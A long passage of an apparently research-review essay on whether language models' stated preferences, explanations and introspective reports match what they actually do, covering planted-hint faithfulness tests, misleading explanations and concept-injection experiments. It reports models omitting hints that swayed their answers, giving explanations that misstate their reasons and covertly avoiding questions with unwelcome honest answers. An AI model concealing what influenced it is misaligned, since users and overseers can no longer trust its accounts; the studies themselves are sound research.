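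Allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas as well lowered many correlations instead, to around zero or below. Many models declined to choose most of the time. If a model gives neutral answers to 98 per cent of the dilemmas, only 60 choices remain for ranking 16 values, so the ranking is mostly noise. A low correlation in that case doesn't show that the model acts against its stated values.

None of the three results is the model's true consistency. The 0.7 shows how well Llama's firm statements match its choices when it has to choose. The third format is more realistic for an assistant that can decline or ask for more details, but a ranking summarises the assistant's behaviour poorly. It would be more useful to report how often the model declines and how often its remaining choices agree with what it said.

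Mahajan and colleagues also tried to make each model's choices match its stated ranking by putting the ranking in the model's standing instructions and telling it to follow the order strictly. This rarely helped and often made the match worse, especially for Claude models. One possible reason is that an action in a dilemma may support several values at once, so the model and the researchers can disagree about which action the ranking favours.

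### Stated and inferred costs in medical decisions

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, numerically compared the preferences models state with those revealed by their choices. They gave four models descriptions of patients and asked them to diagnose the disease, rule it out, or defer. In a separate conversation, they asked for the probability that the patient had the disease. They also asked each model how bad it considered a missed case or a deferral compared with a false alarm.

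If p is the probability of disease, the expected cost of each decision is:

- diagnosing the disease: (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm
- ruling it out: p × cost of a missed case
- deferring: cost of deferral

Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 5 for a missed case and 0.5 for a deferral. For a patient with a 30 per cent chance of disease, the average penalty is 0.7 for diagnosing, 1.5 for ruling the disease out and 0.5 for deferring, so the model should defer. Yamin and colleagues worked backwards from many decisions to the penalties that best explained them. The table shows the percentage of decisions that matched each set of penalties. For the last column, the researchers added the model's own probability estimate to the prompt, collected new decisions and fitted the penalties again.

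| Model | Costs the model stated | Costs inferred from decisions | Inferred costs, with probability in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2 | 82.2 | 86.9 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0 | 74.6 | 100.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8 | 61.3 | 85.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2 | 73.1 | 94.5 |

Judging by their decisions, all four models overstated how much worse a missed case was than a false alarm. The inferred penalties for errors and deferrals have an advantage over the stated ones, because the researchers fitted them to the same decisions they were trying to explain. In some conditions the models also deferred almost every time, which any low penalty for deferral would match. But the stated penalties could have matched those decisions too, and for the first model they failed to do so three times out of four.

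The inferred costs also varied with the prompt. When it included a probability, the models deferred less, as if deferral had become more costly. A model's choices, like its statements, can therefore depend on the format of the question, so a researcher who corrects a model's statement to fit its choices has to specify which choices.

Choices in games are even harder to interpret. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models put more weight on a partner's payoff and on the environment in standard one-off questions than in strategic games. This difference looks like the generosity people show with hypothetical money, but it could reflect beliefs about the other player as well as preferences, as offers in the ultimatum game can.

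In some comparisons, models' stated preferences match their choices more closely. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) compared what models said they preferred with what they chose while moving around a virtual environment, and generally found robust correlations. In a second experiment, though, perturbing the test generally changed the models' responses.

### Making models do what they choose

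Wang and colleagues required 20 models from ten developers to carry out the tasks they chose. In the first experiment, the models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as converting 40 temperatures or 80. In the second, they chose which of two questions to answer, mostly real ones from the website Quora. In the third, they chose between pieces of professional work from nine sectors. To save money, the researchers cut off responses in the third experiment after 300 tokens, or word fragments, but the models had no information about this limit when they chose.

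Many models favoured an option because of where it appeared. To separate this from preference, Wang and colleagues gave each task a score, like a chess rating, and each model a position bias, α:

log₁₀(odds of choosing the first option) = (score of first − score of second + α) / 400

Suppose a model picks crossword clues over sorting 90 per cent of the time when the clues come first and 50 per cent of the time when they come second. The odds of picking the clues are 9 to 1 in the first order and even in the second. Under the formula, position triples the odds when the clues come first and cuts them to a third when they come second. Without the position bias, the odds would be 3 to 1, so the model would pick the clues 75 per cent of the time.

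For professional tasks, Llama 3.3 70B had a bias of 964 points towards the first option, so it would pick the first of two equally attractive tasks about 257 times as often as the second. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of 639 points towards the second. The correction can remove a consistent bias from the scores, but when position almost determines the choice, the answers give little evidence of preference. Models that reasoned before answering had smaller biases on average.

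Most models were more likely to choose the shorter version when the task was tedious, such as sorting words or converting numbers to Roman numerals, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. The comparison held output length constant, so a general tendency to write less can't explain the difference. The difference was larger in more capable models, although this trend could be due to chance among models that didn't reason first.

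Wang and colleagues find this surprising because developers want models to do tedious work. But a list of 160 conversions gives a model more chances to make a mistake than a list of 80, while a joke acronym can hardly be wrong. A model trained to give correct answers might choose the shorter list for that reason, even if it has no aversion to tedium.

The models also avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would probably not welcome. Having such an answer lowered a question's score by 310 points on average, so a model would choose it over an otherwise equally attractive question only about 14 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, because the model avoids having to give bad news, rather than flattering the user. Each model labelled the questions itself, and the size of the effect depended on using those labels instead of the majority's. The models had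 other questions to choose from, so the result doesn't show that they would refuse the question, or lie, if it were the only one.

Nearly every model most liked the questions designed to prompt the kind of writing it produced when free to write anything, which was usually contemplative. A language model wrote these 20 questions, while people wrote the other 180. The researchers tried to make its questions sound human, but the models may still have responded to some sign that a model had written them.

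### Whether a task is a cost to a model

Wang and colleagues argue that having to do the chosen task gives a model a stake in its answer, as real payment does for a person. The stake needn't be money. People who must watch the film they pick also have a reason to choose one they like, but only because they care which film they watch. Likewise, having to do the chosen task gives a model a reason to choose truthfully only if it already matters to the model which task it does, and that is part of what the experiment was meant to test.

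Researchers have other evidence that tedious work is a burden to people, who get tired, demand higher pay or leave. A model gives up no free time by working, and the developer or customer pays for the computing. Wang and colleagues measure effort by the number of tokens a model produces, but acknowledge that exertion, if models experience it at all, may be something other than token count.

A direct test would have models choose between the same pairs of tasks, both when they must perform the task they choose and when they don't have to. If the choices differed, having to perform the task would matter as payment does in studies of hypothetical bias. All three of Wang and colleagues' experiments required models to perform the task, so they can't show whether this requirement changed any choice. They do remove one source of error, because a model that picks metaphors and then writes them has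 followed through on its choice. The choices are therefore useful for predicting which work a model will take on when it can choose, even if it gives up nothing by doing that work.

If a model's preferences act as incentives, it should work harder for outcomes it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman tested this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026). They first asked each model to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving people of one nationality or another, and used the choices to rank the outcomes. The rankings predicted 94 per cent of the choices that had not been used to make them. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese texts. The prompt said that if the work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, taken from either the top or the bottom third of that model's ranking.

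Other language models judged each pair of texts without seeing the promised outcomes. The table includes three further comparisons, with ties left out throughout.

| Prompt tested | Compared with | Wins for the prompt tested (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high | Outcome it ranked low | 51.2 |
| Strong appeal to do well | No appeal | 76.8 |
| "You are world-class" | "You are skilled" | 61.2 |
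| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5 |

The preferred outcomes made no detectable difference to the quality of the models' work. The models could produce better work and the judges could recognise it, since an appeal to do well had a large effect. The models also did worse when winning would fund something harmful, so they were not simply ignoring what would happen if they won. That effect may come from training against harmful requests in general, because Zhou and Ackerman chose the kinds of outcomes that developers had probably discouraged.

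Preferences seem to influence what models recommend more than how well they perform tasks. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute asked five models to compare 72 possible recipients of donations. The resulting rankings correlated at 0.94 to 0.98 with the models' later advice on which of two recipients a user should give to. The models also refused more often to give such advice when they ranked the recipients low. But when correct answers to reading questions would supposedly earn money for a recipient, two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred and the other three didn't. More complex tasks showed no sign of an effect.

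The strong result for donation advice is less impressive than it sounds, because asking a model which charity it prefers is similar to asking which one a user should support. It does show that the answers were more than a quirk of one prompt. *Value Leakage* (2026) later found that models' persistence in a task leading to a donation depended on who would receive it, which suggests that preferences can affect effort as well. Persistence and quality are different measures, so this needn't contradict Zhou and Ackerman.

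A real sacrifice should also matter more the larger it is. Anthropic tests its models on trade-offs between helping a user and changing the model's own circumstances. The blogger thezvi writes in *Fable and Mythos* that the amounts at stake made strikingly little difference to the choices of Claude Mythos 5, a model from 2026. People's survey answers can be insensitive to scale too, but stakes that hardly affect a model's choices are a poor substitute for money.

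*Social Priors* (2026) improves on Wang and colleagues' design. It shows every pair of tasks in both orders and lets the model opt out, so researchers can tell whether the model favours a task or only dislikes it less than the other. The prompts also vary who benefits, and in one version nobody will read the result. If a model chose a tedious task when a user needed it but opted out when nobody would read the result, that would suggest the benefit to the user outweighed whatever made the task unattractive.

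Some preferences differ from one model to the next. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 expressed a preference for more creative and narrative tasks than Claude Opus 4.8 did. Claude Sonnet 5, another 2026 model, showed no aversion to tasks that the user presented coldly or with contempt, which Anthropic says it had not seen in earlier models. So even a well-tested result about one model's choices may not hold for its successor.

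## Whether a model's explanation reflects what produced its answer

Language models can explain almost any answer they give. A model that diagnoses heart disease may cite the patient's age and chest pain, and a doctor may find this convincing. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) calls an explanation plausible if it is convincing or resembles human reasoning, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision. If the patient's age made no difference to the answer, the explanation is plausible but unfaithful. An explanation can also be faithful but unconvincing, as when a model correctly reports that it relied on an irrelevant detail.

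An explanation that a model writes after its answer can't have helped produce that answer, but it may still accurately describe what did. A chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its final answer, can affect the answer because each new word depends on the words before it. It can still leave out something that influenced the model, or include steps that made no difference.

### Planted cues

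Researchers usually don't know a model's real reasons, so they create cases where they know one. In a planted-cue test, they ask the same question with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B when it sees the hint, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful explanation should mention that. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. They biased prompts with suggested answers or with patterns in the position of the right answer, and models followed these cues without mentioning them in their chains of thought.

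In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

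These percentages cover only the answers that a hint changed. Suppose a model answers 100 questions correctly without a hint, switches to the hinted wrong answer on 40 of them, and mentions the hint in 10 of those 40. It scores 25 per cent, and the other 60 questions don't count. *CRoS* (2026) uses only questions that the model first answered correctly and hints that point to a wrong answer, so a switch is less likely to be an ordinary mistake.

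Young gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 more recent reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. The models acknowledged between 39.7 per cent (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9 per cent (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of the hints that influenced their answers. A model's developer and training predicted this rate better than its size did. Small differences between the rates mean little, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

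A keyword search also found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young infers from this gap that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it, though a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway, so the omission needn't be selective. The omission still matters to users who read only the answer. In a medical version of the test, *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), Claude acknowledged misleading hints about half the time, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did. All three chose the hinted wrong answer in at least 74 per cent of cases.

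In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including 2026 releases such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. Their cues showed what kind of answer the user would like, such as a liberal or conservative one. Some cues appeared in the user's message and others in material returned by a software tool, such as an email search. Some stated the preference, while others left the model to infer it.

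Gema and colleagues also set a stricter standard than earlier studies by counting only statements of a decision to suit the user. A chain of thought that mentioned the user's conservatism and then contained an argument for a conservative position would not count without such a statement. If half of a model's answers match the user's preference and 40 per cent of those come with a stated decision, the share of all answers that match without one is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4), or 30 per cent.

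All 15 models stated the decision less often when the preference came through a tool, and less often when they had to infer it. The gap between user messages and tools ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed no model's gap by more than 7 points.

However, some answers that matched a preference may not have been influenced by it. The researchers paired every scenario with two opposite preferences, so a model that ignored the cue but always took the same side would match it half the time. The actual match rates were between 43 and 58 per cent. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by excluding cases where the model took a firm position without a cue, but a match is still weaker evidence of influence than a switch to a wrong answer.

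### What an omission shows

When a hint changes a model's answer but the chain of thought doesn't mention the hint, a reader who takes the chain of thought as a full account of what affected the answer will be misled. The steps it does contain may still have mattered, since a hint can decide between two answers that the model was already likely to give.

Influence is also a matter of degree. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) told small models that a professor, a friend or a dog thought a particular answer was right. On average, a hint multiplied the odds of that answer by a roughly constant factor. The effect persisted even when the prompt warned the model not to trust the source.

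Suppose a hint multiplies the odds of an answer by four. If the model would have chosen that answer 20 per cent of the time without the hint, the odds rise from 1 to 4 to even, and in 100 runs the model gives the answer about 50 times instead of about 20. Nobody can tell which 20 of those 50 answers it would have given anyway, just as nobody could tell which shoppers would have chosen the right-hand stockings wherever they lay. If the hint had instead raised the rate from 1 per cent to 50 per cent, almost every such answer would be due to the hint, and leaving it out of the explanation would be a much more serious omission.

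When a model's explanation leaves something out, we can't tell from the omission alone, as with a person's wrong answer, whether the cause was lack of access, effort or candour. Young describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 worked on 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. The model could evidently report hints in some circumstances, which suggests that lack of access doesn't fully explain the omissions. It needn't have been hiding the helpful hints, because a hint that agrees with the rest of the reasoning needs less discussion than one that conflicts with it.

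Mentioning a hint doesn't prove that the hint affected the model's answer. A model that had learned to list every hint in its prompt would score perfectly on these tests, even if some of those hints had no effect.

### Predicting the model's next answer

Planting a cue in a prompt can test a model's explanation only if the model follows the cue. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that more capable models follow such cues less often, which leaves researchers with fewer cases to study. They propose testing whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. If a model's stated main reason for a diagnosis is the patient's age, an observer should expect a different diagnosis for a much younger patient with the same symptoms.

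The researchers tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model answered questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient had heart disease or whether an employee was likely to leave, and explained its answers. The questions came from seven datasets, one of which consisted of dilemmas about whether a car should swerve. From each dataset, they took 1,000 pairs of an original case and an altered one. In every dataset except the dilemmas, the altered case was another record from that dataset that differed from the original in at most two features. This avoided the unnatural combinations that editing a case by hand can produce.

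Five language models acted as observers. Each predicted the tested model's answer to the altered case, first knowing only its answer to the original case and then with its explanation as well. The researchers measured the improvement as a share of the greatest improvement possible:

normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose the explanations raise the observers' accuracy from 0.72 to 0.80, roughly as they did for Qwen 3 8B. In 100 predictions, the observers would make 20 mistakes instead of 28. The explanations remove 8 of the 28 mistakes, so the gain is 8/28, or 0.29. A gain of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean that the explanations made the predictions worse.

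The explanations helped for all 18 models, with gains of 11 to 37 per cent. The table gives figures for five of them, all in per cent.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain | Highly misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11.0 | 15.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2 | 81.4 | 35.6 | 7.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 34.7 | 7.7 |
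| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 28.4 | 7.8 |

Larger Qwen models gave more useful explanations, but the commercial models showed no clear trend with size. Randomness in the models' answers explains only part of the shortfall. An observer who knew Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer to every question would score 77.8 per cent, more than twice the score for its explanations.

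The gain also depends on which model reads the explanation. Averaged over the tested models, explanations raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy as an observer from 79.4 to 84.2 per cent, removing 23 per cent of its mistakes. They raised Qwen 3 32B's accuracy from 65.0 to 76.9 per cent, removing 34 per cent. Without explanations, the observers predicted too many changes. When the tested model kept its answer, they wrongly predicted a switch 17 to 39 per cent of the time, and explanations cut this to 12 to 20 per cent. Some of this reduction could come from explanations making the original answer sound firm, without revealing why the model gave it.

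### Misleading explanations

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predict wrongly after reading it. This happened in about 5 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Some of these explanations may have been unhelpful rather than misleading, because the definition includes cases where all five observers would also have been wrong without the explanation.

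One of GPT-5.2's explanations was clearly misleading. In a dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that, with equal numbers on each side, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve and kill the men. Someone who believed the explanation would have predicted that it would continue again. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. Both models' choices fit a preference for sparing women, which was not part of the stated principle.

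Most misleading explanations don't seem to arise this way. When models predicted people's incomes, their explanations were more likely to mislead if the altered case changed a person's education or occupation, which are relevant to income, but not if it changed their race, sex or age. Mayne and colleagues conclude that explanations mislead mostly because models struggle to describe how they use complicated evidence, not because they are hiding social bias.

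The gain differed greatly between subjects, averaging 42.8 per cent for questions about diabetes but only 6.0 per cent for the dilemmas. For Gemma 3 12B, the gain on the dilemmas was −30.4 per cent, so observers would have done better to ignore its explanations. A model's good record on medical questions is therefore a poor reason to trust its explanation of a moral choice.

For the Qwen models, the researchers also gave observers the chain of thought instead of the explanation written for the user. The explanations were more useful for predicting the models' behaviour, although they averaged 135 words and the chains of thought averaged 722. Reading more of a model's reasoning is therefore not always the best way to predict what it will do. This doesn't mean the chains of thought are less faithful, since an observer may have trouble finding the important reasons in a long text.

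### Explanations written by other models

Any sensible explanation might help an observer, even if another model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. They used the three strongest models in each family. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9 per cent with their own explanations and 31.7 per cent with the substitutes. The gain was larger with a model's own explanations in all five families, by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points.

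Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage is consistent, but the substitutes gave about 88 to 95 per cent of the benefit, so the observers could have learned most of what they did from an outsider who knew only the question and the answer. In the study by Morris and colleagues, people choosing homes had a clearer advantage over their observers, although the two tests are too different to compare directly.

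The remaining advantage needn't come from introspection either. A model that has learned to associate a short time in a job with leaving it will tend to base its predictions on time in the job and to mention it in its explanations. Another model may have learned to give more weight to low pay. Each would then explain its own predictions better than the other could, even if neither had any access to how it made a particular decision.

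### Reporting preferences learned from examples

Common sense is a good guide to why a model might link chest pain with heart disease. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) instead gave models arbitrary preferences, which common sense couldn't predict. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, training the existing models further on 5,000 example choices by 100 imaginary decision-makers, each with a different kind of decision. Macbeth, for instance, chose between flats that differed in five attributes, such as size and ceiling height.

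The researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The training examples contained his choices but never the weights. After training, the models made new choices on his behalf, and the researchers estimated the weights that best fitted those choices. Across all the decision-makers, the fitted weights correlated with the random ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini, so the models had largely learned the preferences.

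In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the fitted weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. For the original models, without the fine-tuning, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so general knowledge can't account for the accuracy. The models also couldn't have inferred the weights by looking back at their answers, because no conversation contained both choices and reports. Still, a correlation of 0.54 means that the reports accounted for only about 29 per cent of the variation in the fitted weights.

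Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report more accurately. They showed the models the correct weights for 50 of the decision-makers and tested them on the other 50, then swapped the two groups. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, not far below the correlation of about 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found for people choosing homes.

The improvement extended to preferences the researchers had not instilled. The models made choices for 100 new characters, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would pick, based on their existing assumptions about each character. Training on the original characters raised the correlation between reported and fitted weights from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o, and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini.

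This last result is useful for getting more accurate reports, but it is weaker evidence of self-knowledge. Another model with similar ideas about Jean Valjean might have guessed the weights just as well, and the experiment didn't test whether one could. The training may also have taught the models to use the scale from −100 to 100 more sensibly. All the reports concerned the weights of attributes in a choice, so the study doesn't show whether the training would help a model explain a mathematical answer or a refusal.

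Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Training a model to choose low ceilings for Macbeth may also have made it more likely to write that Macbeth dislikes high ones, even if the model never examined how it chooses. Distinguishing between these explanations requires experiments that change a model's internal activity, such as concept injection.

### Changing the stated reasons

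A chain of thought may describe a decision without contributing to it. Researchers can test whether it contributes by changing the text and seeing whether the answer changes. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. Over 99 per cent of the lists included the expected name, which for the scientists was Einstein. They then inserted a thought into the model's reasoning, as though the model had written it, telling it to leave Einstein out. The thought gave either an extreme reason (he was human, and the model hated humans) or a plausible one (propagandists had misused his name).

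Afterwards they asked why the list didn't include Einstein. The table gives the percentages of lists that still contained the expected item and of replies that acknowledged the inserted reason.

| Model | Item still listed, extreme reason | Extreme reason acknowledged | Item still listed, plausible reason | Plausible reason acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4 | 5.1 | 43.6 | 35.3 |
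| Qwen3-235B | 8.1 | 17.9 | 7.1 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8 | 1.0 | 13.9 | 14.2 |

The reasoning text clearly affected the answers, but the later explanations often left it out. Many gave respectable reasons instead, such as a wish to cover a range of scientific fields. The acknowledgement rates may be too low, because the researchers report a follow-up answer for every list, apparently including those that did contain the item. In those cases the model had ignored the inserted thought and had nothing to acknowledge. If all of DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgements came from the other cases, its rate would rise from 35 to about 63 per cent for plausible reasons, but only from 5 to 7 per cent for extreme ones. The method is also artificial, since these models probably wouldn't have written the extreme thoughts themselves.

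Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of a step in a model's own chain of thought by how much it changed the chance of reaching the original final answer. They cut off the chain just before or just after the step and had the model complete it 50 times from each point. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first of these steps made no difference. The second, which identified a wrong sign, raised the chance from about 52 to 94 per cent. The two steps read much alike, and language models were only moderately good at identifying the important steps from the text.

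For a small Qwen model in its reasoning mode, 61 per cent of responses were more likely than not to end in the correct answer from the first step onwards. Du and colleagues say that the model had effectively solved these problems before it began to respond. That doesn't follow, because each of the 50 completions behind the estimate could include further reasoning. Someone who is good at long division is likely to get a problem right, but still has to work it out.

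Researchers can also test an after-the-fact reason by changing the facts it refers to. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) asked models to choose between short profiles and say what was missing from one they had rejected. In about 32 per cent of the specific complaints, the profile already contained the fact the model said was missing. In the other cases, he added either a sentence supplying the fact or an irrelevant sentence of similar length, and asked again.

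With three small models and four options, adding the relevant sentence made the model choose the rejected profile more often than adding the irrelevant one. When only one of the two sentences had this effect, it was the relevant one about three and a half times as often. But the result did not clearly replicate with six options or with three other models. Rastogi's strongest finding was that an irrelevant sentence had more effect in the rejected profile than in one the model hadn't mentioned. Without the irrelevant sentence as a control, he could have mistaken a reaction to any added text for evidence that the stated reason mattered.

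In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to explain their verdict on a text by editing it just enough to reverse that verdict, for example by turning a film review from positive to negative. They then gave the edited text back to the model to see whether its verdict changed. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Asking a model to identify its reasons first made its explanations more plausible, since it edited more of the words that people considered important, but less faithful, since the edits were less likely to reverse its verdict.

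### Why the tests disagree

In July 2026 Herrewijnen and colleagues argued that existing faithfulness tests don't suit models' explanations of their own answers. Many of these tests alter an input, on the assumption that a change in the answer reveals the model's reasons. But a model may answer the same question differently on two occasions, or change its answer because someone removed a comma. It may also ignore the altered text and rely on what it learned in training, or react to something artificial about the alteration.

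Better experiments can deal with much of this. Researchers can repeat each question, compare relevant edits with irrelevant ones as Rastogi did, and use naturally occurring cases as Mayne and colleagues did. An answer that stays the same after an edit is harder to interpret. If a model says it judged a review negative because of the word "dreadful", and still judges it negative without that word, the explanation may be false, or the review may also have contained "boring" and either word might have been enough.

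Herrewijnen and colleagues would also judge explanations by whether they help people make decisions. They accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so researchers would still need to test faithfulness.

Even well-designed tests can give different results for the same model, because they measure different properties of an explanation. Suppose a model assesses patients for heart disease, and every prompt contains a note that the doctor suspects it. The note makes the model more likely to say yes, but the model explains its answers by age and chest pain and never mentions the note. Its explanations will do well on a prediction test, because the note is in every prompt and observers can use the explanations to predict how the answer changes with a patient's age or symptoms. They will fail an omission test, in which a researcher removes the note and sees the answers change.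 If the model gives the same answers when researchers delete its written reasoning, they will also conclude that the reasoning wasn't needed.

DeepSeek-R1 has produced this kind of disagreement in practice. It usually followed thoughts inserted into its reasoning, so the reasoning affected its output, but it mentioned only 39 per cent of the hints that changed its answers. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning without inserting hints or thoughts. They asked models in separate conversations whether X was bigger than Y and whether Y was bigger than X. Some models systematically answered yes to both, or no to both, and gave coherent arguments each time. The rate reached 13 per cent for some models but was only 0.37 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

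The 39 per cent figure covers only answers that a hint had changed, while the 0.37 per cent figure comes from ordinary questions, on which the model may have had little bias to disclose. A model can therefore leave out most of the hints that sway it and still rarely contradict itself. To learn how a model will assess its next patient, a hospital would do best to run a prediction test on similar patients. If the hospital is worried that doctors' suspicions influence the model, it should vary the suspicion and keep the patient the same, because predictions could stay accurate for years without revealing that influence.

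## Whether models can observe the internal states they report

Researchers can test a model's explanation of a decision by changing the question and seeing whether the answer changes. A statement such as "I'm thinking about bread" describes something inside the model, so they have to compare it with the model's internal activity. Unlike psychologists studying people, they can record all of that activity and change any part of it. A model passes each word or word fragment through dozens of layers of calculation, and each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers. Working out what these numbers represent is harder than recording them.

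### What an introspective report requires

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), a study from Anthropic, sets four criteria that a report must meet to demonstrate introspection. The simplest is accuracy. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe how it wrote the poem. Gemini replied that it had read the poem aloud several times, which it cannot do.

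A true report also fails if it isn't grounded, meaning that the model would have given the same report even if its internal state had been different. A model that says it is a transformer, the standard design for language models, is right, but it may only be repeating what its developers trained it to say.

Internality requires the state to influence the report inside the model, without passing through the model's own text. A report fails this requirement if the model mentions bread in three consecutive sentences and then infers from them that it is preoccupied with bread, as any other reader could.

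The last criterion, metacognitive representation, requires the model to register something about its state before putting it into words. Suppose a researcher stimulates the activity that makes a model say "love" and asks the model what it is thinking about. The model may begin "I am thinking about", as replies to that question usually do, and then write "love" only because the stimulation makes that word more likely.

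Comșa and Shanahan would drop the internality requirement. They set Gemini's temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choice, to a low value and asked it to estimate the setting. It correctly said "relatively low", because its recent answers had been consistent and unsurprising. They count this as a minimal case of introspection because the setting caused the report through the text Gemini had produced. Lindsey's stricter standard is more useful to a researcher who already has the transcript and wants to learn something that isn't in it.

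### A concept-injection trial

Lindsey tested whether models' reports are grounded in their internal states by putting known states into models and asking about them. To find the pattern of activity for a concept such as bread, the researcher asks the model to "Tell me about bread", records one layer's activity just before the reply, and subtracts the average activity for the same request about other words. Suppose a layer had only two numbers, which were 3 and 1 for bread and averaged 1 and 1 for the other words. The pattern for bread would be 2 and 0. Injecting it at strength 2 means doubling it and adding it to the layer's activity in a later conversation, which would change 5 and 4 into 9 and 4.

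In the prompt, researchers tell the model that they can inject thoughts into it and will do so on some trials. They then ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. Another model grades the reply. To succeed, the tested model must coherently say yes, name the right concept, and report the detection before it mentions the concept. The last condition guards against the model inferring the thought from its own reply instead of detecting it internally, as it could if it had already written "bread".

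Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials at the best injection strength and layer, roughly two-thirds of the way through the model. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. If half of all trials contain an injection, a "no" is weak evidence because it lowers the probability of an injection only from 50 to 44 per cent. A "yes" is much stronger evidence. The true false-alarm rate could still be 3 per cent, but even then a "yes" would raise the probability to 87 per cent.

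Injected patterns might make a model more likely to say yes to anything. Lindsey therefore injected them while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found that the model did not say yes more often. Random patterns had to be much stronger than concept patterns before Opus reported anything, and then it did so in only 9 of 100 trials.

The ability is unreliable. Opus usually fails to report weak injections, and very strong ones make it produce nonsense. In one failure, it denied detecting anything while the concept "ocean" was active, then added "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When the prompt asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the concept. Successful replies contained details that researchers couldn't check, such as claims of an emotional reaction to the injection.

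Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles choice blindness. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Opus's reply and asked whether it had meant to say it. Opus tended to say it hadn't. But if he also injected the concept of bread into its activity from before the reply, it tended to say the word was intentional. The text was the same both times, so Opus must have drawn on its earlier activity to judge what it had intended. The participants who defended a photograph they had rejected apparently didn't check their memory in this way, although Opus could also be fooled if someone altered its earlier activity.

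### Detecting an injection without knowing its content

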